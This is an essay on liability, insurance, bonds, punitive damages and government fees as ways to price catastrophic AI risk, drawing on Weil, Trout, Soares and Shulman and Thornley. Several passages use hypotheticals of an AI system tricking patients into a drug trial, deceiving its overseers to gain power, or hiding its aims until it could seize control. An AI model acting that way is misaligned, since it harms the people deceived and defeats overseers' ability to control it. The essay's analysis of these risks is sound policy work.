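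Anonymous reports solve that problem, but an insurer cannot use them to charge one developer more than its rivals. It could use them to set conditions for every client, such as fixing a weakness that appears in several reports. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, readers might also guess which one sent a report. The most serious near misses therefore seem better suited to compulsory disclosure, with penalties for hiding them.

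The database Trout and colleagues propose would record which model was involved, whether its developer had released it, what harm followed, how much it cost and what caused it. Some failures would go unrecorded, because an AI agent can seem to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. Trout and colleagues argue that AI companies should find it easier to share data than cyber insurers did, because revealing how often a model invents facts doesn't help attackers or expose personal data. This is true of everyday errors, but a report on how someone got a model to help design a virus would help others do the same, so the database would need a restricted section.

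The number of incidents also means little without the amount of use. AIUC, Trout's employer, estimates that from 2023 to 2025 incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, although Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. An insurer that charges by use might cut its rate on that evidence, even though the danger to the public depends on the total number of incidents, which roughly quadrupled.

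### A deposit the developer earns back

In the schemes described so far, an insurer or agency has to gather the evidence. The economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed in 1990 that whoever creates a danger should have to show how large it is. Under their flexible assurance bond, a company deposits money before it starts an activity. The amount equals the best current estimate of the worst damage the activity could do, and the deposit earns interest. The company gets money back as it shows that the harm has not happened or would be smaller than feared. If harm occurs, the deposit pays for repairs and compensation.

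Suppose a chemical plant could do at most $100 million of damage, and its owner has to deposit that amount. If the cost of capital is 5 percent, the deposit costs the owner $5 million a year. If a $2 million study showed that the worst case was $40 million, the owner would get $60 million back and save $3 million a year, so the study would pay for itself in eight months. Without the deposit, the owner might prefer not to find out how much damage the plant could do. Someone independent would have to check the study, because the owner profits from a low figure.

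Mining regulators have used a simpler version for decades. Before a coal company starts to dig, a 1977 US law requires it to guarantee the cost of restoring the land. Regulators can release up to 60% of the guarantee once the company has refilled and reshaped the pit, and more once plants grow there. They keep the rest for at least five years to make sure the restoration lasts. Most companies buy the guarantee from an insurer instead of depositing cash.

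The guarantees have often been too small. When the operator of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, it left cyanide and acid draining towards the Alamosa River. The state held less than $5 million in guarantees, and the clean-up has cost more than $150 million. Some states also let large coal companies promise to pay for clean-up without depositing anything. Three of the largest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of such promises outstanding, though they later replaced many of them with outside guarantees.

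For AI, the main difficulty is that the worst case exceeds any deposit a developer could make. The developer in the earlier examples has $10 billion of assets. It might be able to deposit $5 billion, which would cost it $250 million a year. But if it proved that its worst case was $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, it would get nothing back, because $100 billion is still twenty times the deposit. A precaution that halved the chance of disaster would earn no refund either, since the worst case would be as bad as before. Costanza and Perrings's scheme therefore gives developers no incentive to produce evidence when the danger is greatest.

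A regulator could instead return the money in stages, as mining regulators do. It might refund $1 billion each time independent testers failed to defeat the developer's safeguards, and each refund would save the developer $50 million a year. The developer would then be rewarded for doing well on the tests, even where the tests were wrong. The final refund would be harder to schedule than in mining, because a mine eventually closes, while people can keep using copies of a model indefinitely once the developer has released it for download.

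A deposit still has the advantage of not depending on an insurer's willingness to sell cover. It also keeps $5 billion available for victims, which the developer might otherwise have spent before the disaster.

### Yearly renewals and the speed of AI

CSIS argues that insurance has adapted faster than law before, in cyber security, where it says insurance "was the only regulator that operated at the speed of the technology". Congress debated the issue from the mid-1990s, but federal rules covered only particular sectors. In the meantime, CSIS says, companies' security practices depended on what cyber insurers demanded.

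CSIS also reports that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify clients' security. Cyber insurers may have moved faster than Congress, but they did not keep up with attackers. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers might have reduced the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021 if they had been able to require precautions such as multi-factor authentication much earlier.

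AI is changing even faster. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that doubling rate, time horizons grow about tenfold over a twelve-month policy, so a model with a 27-hour horizon when the insurer set its terms might have a successor with a horizon of nearly seven working weeks by renewal. Horizons would grow about 1.8 times between quarterly reviews and about 1.2 times between monthly ones.

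Longer tasks don't translate directly into more danger, because developers also improve their safeguards. But an underwriter's information about a client would go out of date at something like this rate. Trout and colleagues recommend charging by use, so that the premium rises during the policy as the client relies more on AI. They would also make claim payments depend on the client following a safety standard that experts update as the technology changes. The client would then be less certain of its cover, and might have to go to court over whether it had followed the latest version of the standard.

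War insurers can reprice cover much faster than once a year. The cost of insuring an oil tanker loaded at Saudi Arabia's main Red Sea port tripled within weeks (Saul, 2026, *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle*). Shipowners commonly buy such cover voyage by voyage. A frontier developer could similarly buy cover for each model it releases, with a new round of tests before each quote. However, a dangerous new ability in a model may go unnoticed for months, unlike a missile strike on a tanker.

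Governments can also act quickly. In 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Insurers sometimes have to wait for state regulators to approve new policy wording, such as AI exclusions. Their advantage over legislatures is that they have to reconsider their terms at every renewal, while a statute can stay unchanged for decades.

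### How prices fall in calm years

Frequent revision helps only if prices follow the evidence, and competition often moves them away from it. When several years pass without large losses, insurers build up capital and compete to use it by cutting prices and relaxing their conditions, which the industry calls a soft market. A large loss then depletes capital and frightens investors, so prices jump and cover becomes scarce, which is called a hard market.

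The next table applies this cycle to $1 billion of cover. It uses the moderate estimate above and assumes that investors accept a lower return when capital is plentiful and demand a higher one after a disaster. The capital itself still earns 4%.

| | Estimated yearly chance of disaster | Return investors want | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 9% | $60 million |
| After five quiet years | 0.91% | 7% | $39 million |
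| After one disaster in five years | 2.7% | 14% | $127 million |

The premium falls by $21 million after the quiet years, although the evidence from those years justifies a cut of less than $1 million. Between the last two rows the premium more than triples, and only about a fifth of that increase comes from the higher estimate of the risk. A developer whose premium fell by a third might reasonably but wrongly conclude that its insurer thought it had become safer.

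Soft markets also weaken the conditions insurers set, because clients can more easily leave a strict insurer. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers and supervisors to insist on minimum security requirements even when prices are falling. Reinsurers are well placed to do this, since an insurer that cannot buy reinsurance has to sell less cover. But reinsurers also compete with each other, and they were cutting prices in 2026.

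Nuclear insurance has largely avoided the cycle. The NRC reported to Congress that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear pool raised its limit from $140 million to $160 million and increased its prices only modestly. In the mid-1980s, when many American businesses could hardly buy liability cover at any price, the pool kept selling it. After September 2001, the pool raised its limit from $200 million to $300 million. American Nuclear Insurers supplied much of the material for this account, so it is not independent, but the limits are a matter of record. The insurer's own timeline shows the limit rising in steps from $60 million in the 1950s.

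The nuclear pool has no direct competitor, and the law requires its clients to buy insurance. An AI mutual could have similar advantages. It would avoid price wars, but its members would have no rival quotes to compare with their premiums to judge whether they were paying too much.

### When insurers withdraw

Insurers can also withdraw cover entirely. During the war between the United States and Iran, liability insurers removed war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026. CSIS calls this a major factor in the strait's closure, because it left shipowners with more risk than they could bear. But Iran was also using missiles, drones and sea mines, and many owners would have kept their ships away even with full insurance.

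Some accounts suggest that cover became expensive but did not disappear. *Marine insurers count $2bn bill* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the market had stayed open throughout, at prices that reflected a conflict with no clear end. It may describe a different kind of cover from the one that was withdrawn. In June, fifteen weeks after the withdrawal, Lloyd's announced extra capacity for ships and cargo in the strait (*Launch of new marine war risk consortium*, 2026). When attacks resumed in July, some war insurers advised owners to pause their voyages (Claims Journal, *Sources*, 2026). Insurers in London were also receiving fewer enquiries (gCaptain, *Hormuz War-Risk Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back*, 2026), which suggests that owners feared the attacks as well as the cost of insurance.

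An earlier case, in Iran, is better evidence that a lack of insurance can stop trade. In 2012 American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for most tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the ships could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. The European Union also stopped buying Iranian oil that year, so the lack of insurance was not the only cause.

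Trout and colleagues fear a similar withdrawal after an AI disaster. They estimate that about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Insurers might suddenly stop covering AI, businesses might stop adopting it, regulators might restrict it, and investors might withdraw their money. The report doesn't estimate how much of the lost output would come from insurers withdrawing, so the total is poor evidence of what better insurance would save. The sequence is still plausible, because a first disaster would raise the estimated risk, use up capital and make investors more cautious all at once.

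If insurance were compulsory, a developer whose insurer withdrew would have to stop work. That would be useful if the developer's own model had proved dangerous, but after a large disaster insurers might drop careful developers along with careless ones. Lawmakers could guard against this by requiring insurers to give a year's notice before withdrawing, and to continue cover during that year at a price fixed in advance.

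Such a rule might cost less than insurers would fear. Suppose an insurer has to keep a $2 billion policy in force for a year after another developer's disaster has raised the estimated risk from 1% to 2.7%. The extra expected loss is about $35 million. If such a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the insurer could cover that loss by adding about $350,000 to a yearly premium of $120 million. The insurer would also have to keep $2 billion of capital behind the policy while investors were demanding much higher returns, which would cost considerably more than the extra claims.

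## Losses too large or too diffuse to compensate

Human extinction would leave no victims to pay, no court to order payment and no insurer to revise its terms at the next renewal. If civilisation collapsed, some people might survive, but money and courts might no longer work. Other harms are survivable, but they are spread so thinly or have so many causes that nobody can say who owes what to whom.

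### Compensation and deterrence

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), Justice Anthony Kennedy distinguished compensatory damages, which make good a plaintiff's loss, from punitive damages, which a court can add to deter and punish wrongdoing. Insurance priced to risk similarly compensates victims through payouts and rewards care through lower premiums.

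Nobody could be compensated after human extinction, but requiring developers to pay in advance for the risk might still give them a reason to reduce it. Ordinary liability insurance would not have this effect, because an insurer could sell cover against extinction for next to nothing, knowing it would never have to pay a claim.

American law might even value extinction at zero, as Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, explained in an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. After a death, the estate can sue for hospital bills and suffering, and relatives can sue for what they lost. In almost every state, nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. A quick and painless extinction would therefore produce no claims. Weil doubts that a court would accept that conclusion, but the same gap makes the law undervalue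 deaths in smaller disasters.

### Paying everyone in advance

Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk who posts as So8res, suggested a direct way to charge for extinction in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023). His argument has four steps:

1. Gambling with other people's lives and property, without the means to pay if the gamble fails, is a form of theft.
2. Liability insurance normally solves this problem, because it lets people with few assets pay for large losses.
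3. Insurance against extinction would never pay out, so the money has to reach people before the disaster.
4. People will accept a small enough risk for a large enough payment, much as they let aircraft fly over their homes.

Soares concludes that AI developers should now pay everyone they endanger, in proportion to the danger, or stop. He says a free market would require this in principle, but he doesn't expect any country to impose it. In practice he wants governments to enforce a worldwide halt to AI development.

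The payments could be enormous. US agencies infer the value of a "statistical life" from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) cites the Department of Transportation's figure of $11.8 million, which implies about $118 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. A developer that imposed that chance of extinction each year would owe Americans about $39 billion a year. If it used the same figure for everyone, it would owe the world's 8 billion people more than $900 billion a year.

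Such figures make sense only for small risks. Someone who would accept $118 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not accept $11.8 million for certain death. Some people would refuse any sum, and people who would never be born could not be paid at all. If the scheme depended on real consent, anyone who refused could veto it. A government would have to impose a price on them, making the payment a tax whose proceeds go to the public.

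Soares would also let developers pay partly with a share of the value their AI creates. This would weaken the deterrent, because they would pay that share only later, and not at all if everyone died.

### Charging for the near miss

Weil would use the courts instead. He first set out his plan in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and was still presenting it in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026). He assumes that developers respond to what they expect to pay. No court could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so when a smaller accident reveals that one could have happened, Weil would have courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't occur.

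Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and tricks people into taking part. The trial harms 100 of them, each of whom suffers $100,000 in damages. A court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages. Weil has suggested that some of the punitive money might go to recipients other than the victims, since its purpose is to deter developers.

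Suppose a developer lets its AI agents work with little supervision. Each year this practice has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm that a court could make the developer pay for, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss that nobody could pay. The expected annual loss is $1 million from the smaller accident and $100 million from the catastrophe, so under ordinary damages the developer would pay for only about 1% of the expected harm. The smaller accident happens once a century on average, so to charge for the catastrophic risk as well, a court would have to add 100 years of that expected loss, or $10 billion, in punitive damages each time.

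Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive award is

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, C_P is this plaintiff's compensation, and C_T is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophe. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. With only one kind of accident, the last fraction is 1, and the formula gives $100 million × ($100 million / $1 million) = $10 billion.

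This works only if C_T is the harm expected before the accident, which is $1 million a year here. Weil suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did. That would be $100 million, and the award would shrink to the same amount. A developer that paid $100 million once a century would bear 1% of the catastrophic risk it created. The drug trial example has the same flaw, because $2 billion is the right award only if the trial was certain to go wrong.

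### Accidents that give no warning

In the example, there are 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, so a developer has to pay a thousandth of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, for each one. If there were ten, the developer would have to pay $1 trillion for each, which no developer could do. Weil uses the same two ratios in *Your AI Breaks It?* to show where his method stops working.

The smaller accidents also have to share a cause with the catastrophe. An AI system that deceives patients to finish a drug trial might, if it had larger goals, deceive its overseers to gain power. A chatbot's misquoting of a refund policy is almost no evidence of that danger. A system that hid its aims until it could seize control might cause no smaller accidents, and Weil accepts that his plan would give developers too little reason to prevent such catastrophes.

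Weil also concedes that developers might eliminate the accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. His formula offsets this up to a point, because the award doubles when an accident becomes half as likely. But no award can exceed what the developer can pay. If the developer made the smaller accident ten times rarer and left the catastrophic risk unchanged, the award would have to rise to $100 billion. A developer that could pay only $10 billion would then expect to pay $10 million a year instead of $100 million.

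### What American courts would allow

Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs would struggle to prove in most AI cases. The Constitution also limits the amount. In the State Farm case, a jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages, and the trial court set compensation at $1 million. The U.S. Supreme Court found the punitive award excessive and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. It added that when compensation is large, the Constitution may limit punitive damages to an equal amount.

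The $10 billion award in the example is 100 times the compensation. If courts cut it to nine times the compensation, the developer would expect to pay $9 million a year for a risk worth $100 million. If they limited it to the same amount as the compensation, the developer would expect to pay $1 million.

Utah's highest court had defended the State Farm award partly because the company would be punished in at most 1 in 50,000 cases. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this argument had little to do with the harm the plaintiffs had suffered. Weil's reasoning is similar to the Utah court's, since he wants damages in the few cases that reach a court to also cover harm that is never litigated.

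A later case may be an even bigger obstacle. Justia's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) records that a smoker's widow won about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, almost the same ratio as in the example. Fortune (2007) reported that the majority never decided whether that was too much. It overturned the ruling because the jury might have been punishing the company for harming other smokers, who were not part of the case. Almost everyone harmed by an AI catastrophe would also be outside the case. But the Court let juries consider the danger to others when judging how reprehensible a company's conduct was, and the award stood after Oregon's courts upheld it again.

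Weil answers that punitive damages exist to add deterrence when compensation deters too little, which can happen without recklessness. State courts could drop the recklessness requirement, but he thinks they probably won't, so he looks to legislatures. A statute would also warn developers in advance, which might satisfy the Supreme Court's demand for fair notice, but it wouldn't make an award of 100 times the compensation proportionate to the plaintiff's harm. A legislature might find it easier to charge developers a fee for the risk than to authorize punitive damages for it.

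### A government premium

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that because governments would have to help after a national disaster anyway, they should charge whoever creates the risk. Any developer that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would equal the government's estimate of the damage multiplied by experts' estimate of its probability. No government could pay after an existential catastrophe, as Trout acknowledges, so for that risk the fee would in effect be a tax on creating the danger.

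In the example, the fee would be $100 million a year. The table compares this fee with punitive damages, assuming the developer can pay an award of up to $10 billion unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Situation | Yearly fee | Average yearly cost of punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | $100 million | $100 million |
| The developer halves the chance of catastrophe | $50 million | $50 million |
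| Courts allow only nine times the compensation | $100 million | $9 million |
| Courts allow only nine times, and the developer halves the chance | $50 million | $9 million |
| The developer can pay only $5 billion | $100 million | $50 million |

Under the nine-times limit, a developer that halved the chance of catastrophe would save nothing on punitive damages, because the award would be $900 million either way. It would still save $50 million a year on the fee.

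Weil's main argument for preferring damages to a tax is that a jury decides after the system has failed, and so knows more about it than anyone did beforehand. But his own rules limit this advantage, because the jury would have to estimate how much risk a reasonable person should have seen when the developer deployed the system. The accident could help the jury choose which dangers to examine, but the jury could not treat it as proof that the risk had been high.

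### Who sets the probability

Trout would survey independent experts and the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer. People earn the most for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict that 20% of them will put the chance of disaster above 1 in 10,000, and 40% do, those 40% earn a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect, so each can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most others do too.

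A developer would still want to understate its own risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its fee, but the developer could then gain by exaggerating the risk from its rivals. He would therefore make sure independent experts greatly outnumbered developers.

The method rewards experts for giving honest estimates, but those estimates can all be wrong. Shulman and Thornley note that in one survey, small changes in the wording of questions produced implausible changes in machine-learning researchers' forecasts. If rewording a question moved the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the fee in the example would rise from $100 million to $1 billion.

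The fee might also fail to reward care. Trout criticises the US government's fees on nuclear plants for depending only on power output. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and his sample survey question concerns the risk from a model of a given size. Two developers with equally large models would then pay the same, however different their safeguards. Avoiding this would require surveying experts about each developer separately, and outside experts may know little about a developer's safeguards.

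Soares mentions prediction markets, where people bet money on future events. Nobody can collect a winning bet on extinction, so pessimists would have no reason to place one. They could instead borrow money now and agree to repay extra if the world survives. But for a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the fair extra charge on a $100 loan would be about a tenth of a cent a year, far too little to distinguish from everything else that affects interest rates.

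Forecasts of safeguard tests would be easier to check, and a government could give more weight to forecasters with good records. But no forecaster would have a record of predicting the last step, from a defeated safeguard to a catastrophe.

Weil points out that regulation and subsidies also depend on an estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. But a rule against a dangerous practice requires only a judgement that the risk is too high, not the numerical estimate needed to set a fee.

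### A price or a permit

At its early 2026 revenue, Anthropic could pay the $100 million fee with about 0.3% of its annual revenue. A developer might pay and carry on as before, feeling that it had bought the right to do so. Economists would accept that outcome if the fee matched the harm and the practice was worth more than $100 million a year. A correct fee would also stop the most dangerous practices without a ban, since a 1% yearly chance of the $10 trillion loss would mean a fee of $100 billion.

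The danger is that a government sets the fee far too low. For most risks, it could raise the fee after the first few losses, but after extinction it could not, and the fees already collected would help no one. A fee therefore seems best suited to risks that a regulator has already judged low enough to allow. For higher risks, a ban would be safer, because the regulator would need to know only that the risk was too high, not by how much.

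### Harms with no clear culprit or victim

Before he worked on AI, Weil argued for a carbon tax. A tax works better than lawsuits for carbon dioxide because emissions can be measured, but a flood can't be traced to one driver's exhaust. He thinks the reverse is true of AI accidents, because victims can often identify the system that harmed them, but its danger is hard to measure in advance.

Neither insurance nor a fee would help much with some slow harms from AI. Suppose AI-generated falsehoods cost each of 330 million Americans $30 a year through worse decisions, or about $10 billion in total. Few people would sue over $30, and none could show which system had caused their loss. A tax on every AI-written page would fall equally on accurate and false pages, so it would give developers no reason to prevent the falsehoods. A government would instead need rules about particular uses.

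Sometimes the victims are known but the chain of causes is too long for liability to cover. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that hurts people. The victims could sue OpenAI but not Meta. In principle, a government could still charge Meta a fee for adding to the race, because a fee doesn't require a plaintiff. But experts would first have to agree on how much the release had sped up other developers, which seems unlikely. Weil thinks such releases may need direct regulation.

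Weil (2024) adds in *The limits of liability* that officials respond more to political than to financial pressure. If a government took over the leading AI companies, lawsuits would do little to make them careful. A fee would do no better, since the government would be paying itself.

### What prevention is already worth

A government can also pay for prevention itself, regardless of who created the danger. Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing global catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of one in the next decade at about 1.85%.

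Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and expect it to lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans alive today. Using the values Shulman and Thornley prefer, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

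The weakest figure is the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement, not a measurement. On the cautious assumptions, the package would fail the test if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by less than about 0.06 points. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. The AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

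Trout's fee could help to pay for such work. If five developers each paid $100 million a year, they would raise $5 billion over a decade, half of the AI budget. Trout would use the money to match developers' own spending on safety research, through a formula called quadratic financing:

total for a project = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the developers' contributions. A project that one developer supports with $4 million gets no extra money, while a project that four developers support with $1 million each gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. Research that helps everyone therefore gets the most public money, which reduces each developer's temptation to let its rivals pay.

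With so few developers, the formula would be easy to exploit. Four of them could each split $4 million equally among four projects, one from each company. The government would then add $48 million, even if the projects were product tests on which the companies would have spent the same amount anyway. Trout wants defences against collusion. The simplest might be an independent panel that could refuse to match projects that benefit only the company running them.
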